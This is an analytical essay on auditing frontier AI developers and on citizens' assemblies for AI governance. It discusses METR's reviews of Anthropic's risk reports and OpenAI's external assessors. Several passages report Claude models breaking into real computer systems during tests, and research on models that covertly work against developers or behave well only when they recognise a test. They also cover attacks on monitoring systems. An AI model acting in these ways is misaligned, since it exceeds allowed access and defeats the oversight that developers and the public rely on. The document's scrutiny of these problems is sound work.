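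In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. While preparing material for an outside review by METR in August, its staff found transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth case. The company then searched some 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). As with China's departing audit partners, the prospect of outside review seems to have improved the work before the review began.

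OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice; six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) to date; a second study of its monitoring is planned |
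| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and manipulation; six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

The terms are narrower than Altman promised. Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

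The restriction on conversations could stop the most useful ones, because an employee who had seen a test result disappear would be unlikely to raise it with an assessor who had to tell OpenAI first. SB 53 doesn't solve this. It protects employees who take concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but not those who take them to an outside evaluator.

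Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo won the right to explain the limits on its reporting. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can describe how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

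The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also questions the independence of Goodfire's part, since its findings go mainly to OpenAI's staff. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

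### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The most revealing audit so far came from the older, more limited kind of access. In August 2026 Anthropic published a long assessment of catastrophic risks from its models, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), with some passages removed. One part concerned misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's argument that the risk was low had several layers:

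- The models were unlikely to be good at doing harmful things secretly.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knew about was unlikely to cause much harm.
- Severe misalignment that it did not know about was very unlikely, judging by earlier models, by experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, by how it had trained the new ones and by tests of their behaviour.
- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage.

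Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic promised in September, because METR had started the review before then. So they could judge whether the evidence in the report supported its conclusion, but could not look for evidence that Anthropic had left out.

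Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had claimed. But they based this mainly on the first layer of the argument, the models' limited abilities, rather than on the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

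Their reason for agreeing therefore weakens as models become more capable. A model's aims matter less if it can't do serious harm in secret, but once it can, the case for safety has to rest on the evidence about its aims and the quality of the monitoring, which METR found much less convincing.

METR (2026) had warned in March, in its review of an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, that the model might know when it was being tested, which would make good behaviour in tests less informative. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden harmful aim, and that the tests would expose such an aim half the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. If the model recognises most tests, so that they would expose only one hidden aim in five, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8 per cent. If all the tests share this weakness, a clean result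 is weak evidence however many the company ran.

The internal version also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led METR to think that the monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, none of which altered a conclusion. The published criticism is good evidence that METR did not soften its findings much. But an evaluator that knows the company can block publication may still write more cautiously, and readers cannot see what it chose to leave out.

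### Deep access and missing evidence

METR had much better access for its next assessment. Between August and October, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers, so it could judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models themselves (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

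Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or three times the old one. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated the boost to their own work at about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait weeks for a model to train.

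Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still describe where the gaps were. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

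Brinsa gives an example of how much a public summary can lose. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had substantially sped up the company's research but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under a twofold speed-up, and it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because Anthropic uses the pace of its research to judge when it has reached a more dangerous stage. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning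 threshold.

METR's access had given it much better knowledge than the public had, which made its independence more important. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks that independence. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building where some AI company employees also have desks. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has given.

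METR's income makes it less dependent on AI companies than Gyges suggests. METR says it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, although the companies also give it access and free use of their models. It has also publicly criticised Anthropic several times. In May, for instance, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Gyges's point about authority is stronger, because Anthropic could end its agreement with METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors.

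The small number of evaluators is another weakness. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in early 2026, and now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its methods miss a type of fault at one company, they will probably miss it at the others.

### Designs for an audit regime

Compulsory government testing would be one way to remove the developer's control. The government would choose and pay the testers, and a company could not withdraw. The tests of GPT-5 and Mythos 5 show that officials already have some of the necessary skills. The main objections are that politicians or companies can also capture government testing, and that secret standards would hide this. An institute testing models for a government eager to beat foreign rivals might face pressure to pass them.

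Dean Ball, an American policy writer, proposed a private alternative in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to set standards for developers and certify those that met them. Joining would be voluntary, but certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm their customers caused by misusing a model. The government would review the licensed bodies, and if it withdrew a body's licence, every developer certified by that body would lose the protection.

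Ball's design would let private bodies hire specialists at market salaries and revise their standards faster than a legislature can. But they would compete for the companies they supervise, as auditors in Gujarat did when polluting plants chose their own. The threat of losing a licence gives them a reason not to be lenient, though a government might hesitate to revoke one if that would expose several of the country's largest companies to lawsuits. Protection from lawsuits also removes one of a developer's reasons to prevent misuse.

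Politico published Anthropic's own proposed bill on 16 October 2026, after the company had circulated it privately in Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws ("Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash", The Next Web, October 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others than a rival bill, the Frontier Act. He was not sure Anthropic's bill would be better than no federal law, because of how much state law it would displace.

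The court test in Anthropic's bill puts the burden of proof on the government. In its October review, METR thought the risk was low but the evidence too poor to rule out misalignment. A government with the same findings would have no case for blocking the model, because it could show only that the company had not proved the model safe. *Zero Trust AI Governance*, a 2023 plan from advocacy groups, would instead require the company to prove compliance. That would be safer, but it could also keep a harmless model off the market for years if nobody knew how to prove it harmless.

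The table compares these arrangements by the conditions that made audits effective elsewhere. It leaves out Anthropic's bill, which would mainly affect who may act as an evaluator and what the government must prove.

| | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who rechecks | What the public sees | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's funders, with free model use from companies | Nobody regularly | Conclusions, and the evidence Anthropic does not remove | Nobody directly |
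| California and New York laws | Developer, if it uses one | No rule | Nobody | Frameworks and release reports | Attorney general, with fines of $1–3 million |
| EU law and code | Developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations | Commission, for its own evaluations | Commission, if it chooses | Mostly company summaries | Commission, with fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| US and UK institutes | Government | Taxpayers | Sometimes each other | Selected findings | Nobody directly |
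| Ball's licensed bodies | Developer, from a licensed list | Probably the developer | Government reviews the bodies | Whether a developer has a certificate | The body and the government, by ending legal protection |

Rechecking auditors' work is the weakest part of the current system. METR and a researcher from another organisation spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities, and METR had done the same at Anthropic in March, but neither exercise was a regular check on another auditor's work. A regulator could pay a second evaluator to repeat a sample of the first one's tests without warning. A levy of 0.1 per cent on a developer with revenue of $20 billion would raise $20 million a year, so finding enough qualified people would be harder than funding the checks. Each person given deep access also adds to the risk of a leak. METR reported that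 attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in 2026, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

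## Citizens' assemblies on AI: what has been tried and proposed

Companies, officials and specialist evaluators now decide how much risk from AI is acceptable. In an October 2026 Politico interview, Sam Altman contrasted OpenAI's approach to safeguards with Anthropic's, saying that people should tolerate "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers them. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

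Since 2022, several companies and public bodies have asked ordinary people about AI and related technology. The companies mostly used surveys or recruited samples. A few public bodies and universities drew panels by lot and gave them time to hear evidence, but asked them about government policy and everyday uses of AI rather than the conduct of frontier developers.

### What companies have asked the public

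In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow. The participants, who roughly matched the adult population, proposed rules and voted on one another's through Polis, an online tool that shows which statements win support from people who otherwise disagree. Researchers turned the popular rules into a constitution, a written set of principles that a developer uses in training. They then trained a model on it and compared that model with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. Landemore notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) that the model trained on the public's constitution was less biased in some areas.

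The participants never met and heard no witnesses, so the exercise was closer to a survey than to a citizens' assembly. Anthropic set the question and decided what to do with the answers. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which according to Landemore a small internal team wrote with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. Anthropic has also used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they use AI and what they hope for from it. The sample is large but includes only people who already use the product.

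OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme gave $100,000 each to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, 2024). The company then formed a "Collective Alignment" team to continue the work. This led to a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about the Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, deferred others and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility". Landemore, who advised the grant programme, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

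Meta's Community Forums came closer to real deliberation. Meta ran them with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which recruits representative samples, gives them briefing papers, and has them talk in small online groups and question experts. A 2022 forum on bullying in virtual reality had nearly 6,500 participants from 32 countries. Forums in 2023 and 2024 covered generative AI, including how open chatbots should be with users and how long they should keep data. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, reports 1,500 participants from six countries for these two, while Landemore counts more than 1,000 in each. Participants accepted many uses of chatbots as long as companies told users enough about them. Stanford has since announced a joint forum on AI agents with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies.

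As associate director of the Stanford lab, Siu has a stake in these forums, but she argues that voluntary exercises are not enough. Kris Rose, who helped build Meta's programme, has a similar view of the early consultations on AI. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), he writes that many of them seemed merely "nice to have" and proved easy to keep separate from core governance.

### Panels drawn by lot

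In March 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, then led by Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 random phone numbers and used a lottery to select about 450 volunteers who matched the population. They met online for a day, in groups of about ten, to discuss fraudulent advertising and AI-generated falsehoods on internet platforms. That July, Taiwan's legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who is paying for advertisements. Tang credits the assembly, but scam advertisements with faked celebrities had already angered the public, so the government might have acted anyway. The government that convened the assembly could also legislate, so it could bind the platforms whether or not they agreed with the panel.

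The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, ran an assembly chosen by lottery for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. Its report, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), gives unusually full details of who took part. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of those invited, 734 filled in a questionnaire, and 177 of these (2.5 per cent of everyone invited) volunteered for all four days. The organisers then drew 40 participants by weighted lottery.

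| | Questionnaire | Volunteers | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| University degree | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The lottery left too few graduates where there had been too many, and only partly corrected the shortage of people on the political right. The first column is drawn only from the tenth of people who replied, and the organisers suspect that the technical subject put off some who felt they knew little about AI.

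The Swiss panel had more control over its agenda than most. The organisers chose the broad subject, and the members sorted their concerns into eight groups, picked five and wrote 20 proposals. These included a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit good practice, and a levy on providers that cause lasting job losses. The members also asked for long-term research funding and named EPFL as one possible recipient. An EPFL professor had given the opening presentation on AI and spoken again the next day. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and support for research is common anyway, but a panel on AI developers would need an organiser with less to gain. No authority had promised to act on the proposals, which the organisers offered as material for later debates.

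The Snohomish County assembly met over three weekends in spring 2026 to consider how the county should use AI in its own services. A non-profit, Civic Genius, ran it, and the county council had passed a resolution supporting it and agreeing to receive its recommendations. Barrett and Greene report that five foundations funded it. Besides mailing invitations, the organisers hand-delivered about 250 letters to social services and care providers to reach people without permanent addresses. KNKX reports that 29 members took part. Each received $500, and the organisers provided childcare.

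Recommendations needed 80 per cent support in an anonymous vote, and 35 of more than 50 passed, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The members wanted humans to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when AI had answered a resident's email, and a board of experts, residents and employees to classify each system by risk and plan its audits. A proposal that the county should not use AI to replace whole departments got 79 per cent, one vote short of passing if all 29 members voted.

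Some members objected to the limits on the question. Facilitators kept steering them back from the environmental effects of data centres to what the county directly controlled. A few members then wrote their own list of environmental proposals, which the organisers agreed to attach as an appendix. Members were surprised to learn how much AI the county already used, including a tool that suggests questions to emergency call operators. They could not ask county staff about it, because the county executive kept employees away to protect the panel's independence. Such a rule would do much more harm to a panel examining a frontier developer, because the developer's employees may be the only people who know what its tests found.

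The council recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, 2026). Council members had said they would consider turning the recommendations into law, but had not committed to adopting any. National Civic League, which supported the project, describes Snohomish as the first US community to tackle AI policy in this way. That can be true only among local governments, because the Center for New Democratic Processes lists a 2023 US Public Assembly on High Risk AI among its projects, alongside Bozentko's *Culver City Civic Assembly Participants' Report Now Available* (2026).

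| Exercise | How people were chosen | Who set the question | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | Recruited sample | Anthropic and its partner | A research model, and one principle for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI grants, 2023–24 | Ten teams, by competition | OpenAI, then each team | A new team inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI survey, 2025 | Survey | OpenAI | Some changes to the Model Spec |
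| Meta forums, 2022–24 | Recruited samples | Meta, with Stanford | Advice to Meta, and a plan for a joint industry forum |
| Taiwan, 2024 | Lot | Government | An anti-fraud law four months later |
| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | Lot | University, then the panel | A published report |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | Lot | Organisers, within county services | Recognition by the council |

None of these exercises could bind a developer. The companies consulted people about how products should behave, and no one asked a panel whether a company should release a model or how fast it should build the next one.

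### Landemore and Tang's stag hunt

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes that a citizens' assembly consider the pace of frontier AI development. It starts from the week in September 2026 when Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both said that frontier development should slow down. Elon Musk agreed, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had already asked Washington to support an international slowdown. The companies kept racing because each feared that the others would not stop. A race between the United States and China is also behind this competition. American companies and officials' main argument against binding rules is the danger of a Chinese victory, so ending the race between governments would remove the companies' best excuse.

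Landemore and Tang think such a race is a stag hunt, though people often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, named after a story of Rousseau's, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. Each can leave at any time to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, and takes the hare only if he expects somebody else to leave.

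The difference shows up in a simple example with two companies. Suppose each gains 4 if both slow down. A company that races gains 3 whatever its rival does, and a company that slows down alone gains nothing. If p is the chance that the rival will slow down, slowing down is the better choice when

4 × p > 3,

so a company should slow down if it is more than 75 per cent sure of its rival. Now suppose that racing while the rival slows down is worth 5. Racing is then better in every case, and no amount of trust helps. That is a prisoner's dilemma, and only an outside force that changes the payoffs can end it.

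With more companies, each needs very high trust in the others. If six companies must all hold back for the slowdown to work, each depends on the other five. If each of those five is 90 per cent likely to comply, the chance that all do is only 59 per cent, so a company with these payoffs should race. To hold back, it needs to be about 94 per cent sure of each one.

Landemore and Tang therefore want each side to be able to see that the others are keeping their word, which they call assurance. This requires verification and a witness that every side believes. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit could do some of the verifying. But the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company would have little reason to trust their reports, and a rival government even less. As the witness, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents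 humanity's diversity and is independent of the developers and national governments.

Landemore and Tang's argument assumes that a shared slowdown is worth more to each side than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that expects a lead to be lasting and safe would not agree, and for that government the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The chief executives' statements are weak evidence either way, because a company that meant to keep racing would also want its rivals to slow down and would have called for everyone to do so. Letting in evaluators is better evidence, because it burdens the company and makes cheating easier to detect.

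A lay assembly would also learn about the companies' conduct mainly from the evaluators. If Beijing doesn't trust an American evaluator, it may not trust 100 citizens who have heard that evaluator's report. In nuclear arms control, the United States and Russia sent their own inspectors to each other's bases. AI companies would resist this because a rival's inspector would learn their methods. That is a reason to want a neutral witness, but an assembly's neutrality would depend on who gathers its facts. An assembly chosen by lot would be more useful for addressing the companies' other advantage, their control over the thresholds, because the acceptable level of risk, and so the acceptable pace, is a question of values.

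Choosing the members would be difficult. A panel of 100 drawn in proportion to the world's population would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and four from the United States, which is home to most frontier developers. American politicians might reject such a panel's verdict on American companies. Giving the United States and China equal numbers might reassure both governments, but the panel would no longer represent the world's population. Members from authoritarian countries might fear punishment at home for their votes, though secret ballots would reduce that danger.

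### Landemore's three tiers of consultation

In 2023, Landemore, Sorota and Tang, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had already suggested random selection as a way to govern AI. Landemore still prefers a process that meets in person in as many countries as possible and ends in a global citizens' assembly. In August 2026 she argued that there may be no time for it, and proposed to begin with something faster. The three tiers are:

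1. **A consultation by chatbot.** AI companies would use their own products to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. Models would combine the answers into a draft global constitution within months, with separate results for regions that disagree.
2. **An online deliberation.** People would discuss the draft with one another in real time, with AI facilitators, and correct it.
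3. **Assemblies and referendums.** Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly. It could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

If events moved too fast for the later tiers, there would still be a rough statement of what the public wants. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, more people than any government can question at once.

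A large consultation can still be unrepresentative. In the Swiss questionnaire, 13 per cent of respondents had not used any AI tool in the previous year, and the chatbot consultation would miss such people however many millions took part. They may well be more hostile to AI than its users. Landemore accepts that the result would have limited legitimacy, but replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them instead of starting again. This comparison supports her case only if someone corrects the first draft, and the companies that ran the consultation might be content to leave it as it is.

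Landemore also responds to concerns about the models that would write the draft. The Economist compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey, which covers 88 countries, and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Some models were more secular or individualist than any country surveyed. If one model wrote the draft, the only record of why it kept some views and dropped others would also be its own account. Landemore suggests having several models debate so that their disagreements are recorded, though she concedes that a few companies would control them all. She therefore wants people to argue over the text in the later tiers. Essays in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* criticise systems that replace citizens with AI simulations of them. Landemore's plan would consult real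 people, but in the first tier they would talk only to an AI.

The finished constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which no court enforces as a treaty but which governments and campaigners cite. She expects those who refused to take part to face consequences, such as exclusion from joint safety research or from favourable access to chips. Somebody would have to impose those consequences, and one of the two racing powers is among the governments that control the supply of chips.

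Her experience at OpenAI is a reason to doubt that companies will do this voluntarily. She asks Amodei, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg to begin, and wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies would not own the result. The UN already has a timetable for talks between governments. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that wants community assemblies and global deliberation to inform such talks, sent its recommendations for the next UN dialogue on AI in July 2026.

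### Two bodies with power over developers

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026). Its 100 members would be randomly selected Americans serving for two years. After three months of training, they would choose three constitutions for AI models. A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to offer a model trained on one of the three.

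The Council would choose among texts submitted by AI companies, universities, non-profits, or any member of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that already tests models, would check submissions for gaps and dangers, then monitor how models trained on them behaved. If advances in AI made a chosen text inadequate, the Center could call the Council back to amend it. Each new Council could keep, change or replace its predecessor's choices.

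Choosing among submissions is easier than drafting them, which partly answers the objection that lay people lack the skill, but it gives influence to whoever writes them. If most of the serious submissions came from developers, the Council would mostly be choosing among company texts. Experts from government and industry would also prepare the training, so companies would help teach the people who judge their work. Frazier could reduce both problems by giving the Council its own budget for advisers and letting it amend submissions from the start. Companies could also get to know the members over two years, though one friendly councillor in 100 would be less useful to them than a friendly official.

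Federal contracts would not cover every model. Frazier points out that developers could still sell models trained to other standards, and a company could train one version for the government and another for everyone else. He expects large firms and non-profits to prefer the approved version, which would extend the Council's influence, but nobody has tested this. The rule would also need White House support, and the government can use its buying power to weaken safeguards. One Project, an American non-profit that campaigns for economic democracy, cites the US Department of War's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove safeguards from its models. Setting the Council's role in law would protect it better than a purchasing policy that the next administration could cancel.

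Frazier says his plan is open to many questions and may have fatal flaws. He also describes earlier attempts that disappointed. Facebook once let its users vote on some of its policies, but too few did. Its later Oversight Board, made up of lawyers, former politicians and other prominent people, reviews content decisions and has struggled with the number of appeals. Rose, who worked at Meta, thinks more highly of the Board and sees Frazier's Council as a possible step from public input to public oversight.

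The most ambitious plan, One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, calls for a Global AI Assembly (GAIA) modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Citizens' assemblies would set goals for AI and decide which risks it must not create. An expert technical body, answerable to the assemblies, would turn those goals into standards. Cities and states would hold their own assemblies on local matters such as data centres.

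GAIA would rely on governments and others to enforce its decisions, through export controls on chips, existing laws such as the EU's AI Act, taxes, lawsuits and conditions on subsidies. One Project also wants the public to hold controlling shares in the largest AI companies. It thinks the most likely opportunity for this is a crisis in which a company needs a bailout and the state asks for shares in return.

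One Project answers the objection that AI is too complicated for citizens by saying that they would set goals and limits while experts did the engineering. This is a good answer for questions of value, but many limits mix value with fact, and the assemblies would need a way to check whether the technical body had interpreted them faithfully. One Project also answers the fear of delay by saying that an assembly can produce policy in weeks. Snohomish's members needed only three weekends, but the council had backed the project the summer before and received the final report the following July. A standing body with members already drawn would be quicker.

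The third objection is that democracies would slow down while China did not. One Project replies that GAIA needs only the countries that control the supply of advanced chips, just as the nuclear agency did not need Soviet agreement on every point. But the Soviet Union was a founding member of that agency, and China might not join GAIA at all. Chip controls could slow Chinese developers, but they would not give American companies the assurance Landemore and Tang think those companies need. One Project also wrongly claims that France's citizens' convention on climate produced binding recommendations. President Macron promised to pass them on unfiltered, but his government then weakened or dropped many.

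| | Landemore and Tang | Landemore's tiers | Frazier's Council | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Act as a trusted witness to a slowdown | Write a global constitution for AI | Choose three constitutions for models | Set goals and forbidden risks |
| Members | Citizens representing humanity's diversity | Chatbot users, then online groups, then assemblies | 100 Americans drawn by lot, for two years | Assemblies drawn by lot, from local to global |
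| Evidence | Verification by outside evaluators | Participants' views, and later expert evidence | Training from government and industry, and federal tests | Expert briefings and a technical body |
| Power | Assurance, without coercion | Reputation, and exclusion of those who refuse | Federal contracts | Chip controls, laws, taxes and public shareholdings |
| Main weakness | May not be a stag hunt | Companies would run the first tier | Others write the choices | Needs several governments to act |

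Frazier's plan could start with the fewest new institutions, because a single government could adopt it. GAIA would have the most power over developers and would need the most agreement to create.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests smaller tasks that would not require a new world body. An assembly could meet before an emergency to set limits on what officials may do, since there would be no time to consult anyone once the emergency began. Another could review afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately.

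Some critics think the approach puts too much weight on temporary panels. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy should pay more attention to the lasting publics that shape how people act together, and to how AI may change them. An assembly that dissolves after its report cannot check whether anyone carried out its advice. The Snohomish members seem to have seen this problem. One of them, Mhindra Lukka, told KNKX that the oversight board they proposed would be needed to continue the work after they had gone home.

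## Whether the public would have reason to accept a lot-drawn overseer

People could reject a panel's decision about an AI company even if the panel were fairly drawn, well informed and honest. The panel would also need legitimacy. Philosophers mostly use the word to mean a right to decide, which gives even those who disagree a good reason to comply, while survey researchers use it to mean that people do in fact accept the decision-maker. One can exist without the other, as when people accept a popular dictator who has no right to rule or ignore a court that has the right to decide. An overseer of AI developers would need both, because a company that lost its case would seek public support for defying the decision.

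### The case for rule by lot

Some philosophers believe that bodies drawn by lot have a better claim to make laws than elected parliaments. Alexander Guerrero, who proposed the idea in 2014 and expanded it in his book *Lottocracy*, would divide a legislature's work among many panels, each covering a single subject. He argues that elections are meant to make politicians answer to the public, but few voters can follow what their representatives do on technical questions, so an industry with a lot at stake can win the representatives over unnoticed.

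Landemore's *Open Democracy* (2020) proposes giving lot-drawn panels much of the work of parliaments. In an excerpt from her 2026 book *Politics Without Politicians*, published by Talking Points Memo, she argues that voters only consent to power by choosing who will rule them, while Athenians exercised it by taking turns at ruling. She also points out that Athens moved the making of new laws from its open Assembly to smaller panels called *nomothetai* after aristocrats had persuaded the Assembly to vote for the coups of 411 and 404 BC. Landemore interprets this change as protecting equality from gifted speakers, though she acknowledges a debate over whether Athens chose the panels by lot.

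*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, applies a similar principle to AI, that everyone should have a part in governing the technology because everyone will feel its effects. That is a good reason to give the public a say, but not to prefer a lottery to a vote. If a country of 50 million drew ten panels of 100 every year, a person eligible for 60 years would have about a 1 in 830 chance of ever serving.

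### Obeying people one did not choose

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that a binding panel would require everyone else to defer blindly (summarised in Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger, *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, 2024). A panel may start out as a cross-section of the public, but its members hear evidence and often change their minds, and from then on they no longer think as the public does. People outside the panel do not know whether its majority shares their interests and values. Lafont would therefore limit panels to giving advice and encouraging wider debate.

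Oregon's review panel opposed longer prison sentences, but the voters then passed them. If the panel had had the final say, two dozen people would have overruled a majority of the state's voters. On Lafont's view, that would have been undemocratic even if the panel was right.

Defenders of panels can reply that people already obey strangers they did not choose, including jurors, judges and the officials who approve medicines. This reply is strong when the strangers apply a standard that an elected legislature has set, as trial jurors do, but weaker when a panel decides how much danger from AI is acceptable, because the panel would then be setting the standard. Defenders can also reply that voters could authorise the method of selection instead of the individual members, by creating the panel through a law or referendum. Voters would then have consented to the arrangement, but they still could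 not replace members whose judgement they came to distrust.

Other critics doubt that lot-drawn lawmakers would stay independent. *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022), by the political theorist Samuel Bagg, draws on two of these critiques. Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick argue that members who served for years would form factions and build careers, and so become as open to favours as politicians. Members with shorter terms would depend more on the staff who brief them. Lachlan Umbers expects those staff to become powerful and lobbyists to concentrate on them.

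Abolishing elections would also take away everyone's vote. An election gives each adult the same small amount of power and lets the losers organise and try to win next time. People who disliked a lot-drawn legislature's decisions could only hope for a luckier draw. This is a serious objection to replacing a parliament, but it hardly applies to a panel that oversees AI developers. Nobody now votes on whether a company may release a model, so the panel would take power from executives and appointed officials.

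### Bagg's case for oversight instead of lawmaking

Bagg shares the critics' doubts about lawmaking by lot, but thinks those doubts have led people to overlook a better use for lotteries. Historically, he argues, lotteries mostly served to stop any one group from taking over public institutions. Medieval Italian republics used them to prevent factions from manipulating elections, and England used them to protect jury trials from the powerful. For this to work, the people chosen had to be independent of the competing factions, but they did not have to resemble the population.

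Bagg argues that a lottery closes three routes to capture. A company cannot influence who gets the job. It cannot tempt members with their next job, because ordinary people do not have careers as regulators to advance. And members do not share the habits and blind spots of the political class. Someone could still offer bribes or make threats, but the police can detect those more easily than a hint of a good job in two years' time. However, a lottery also excludes good reasons for choosing someone, such as skill.

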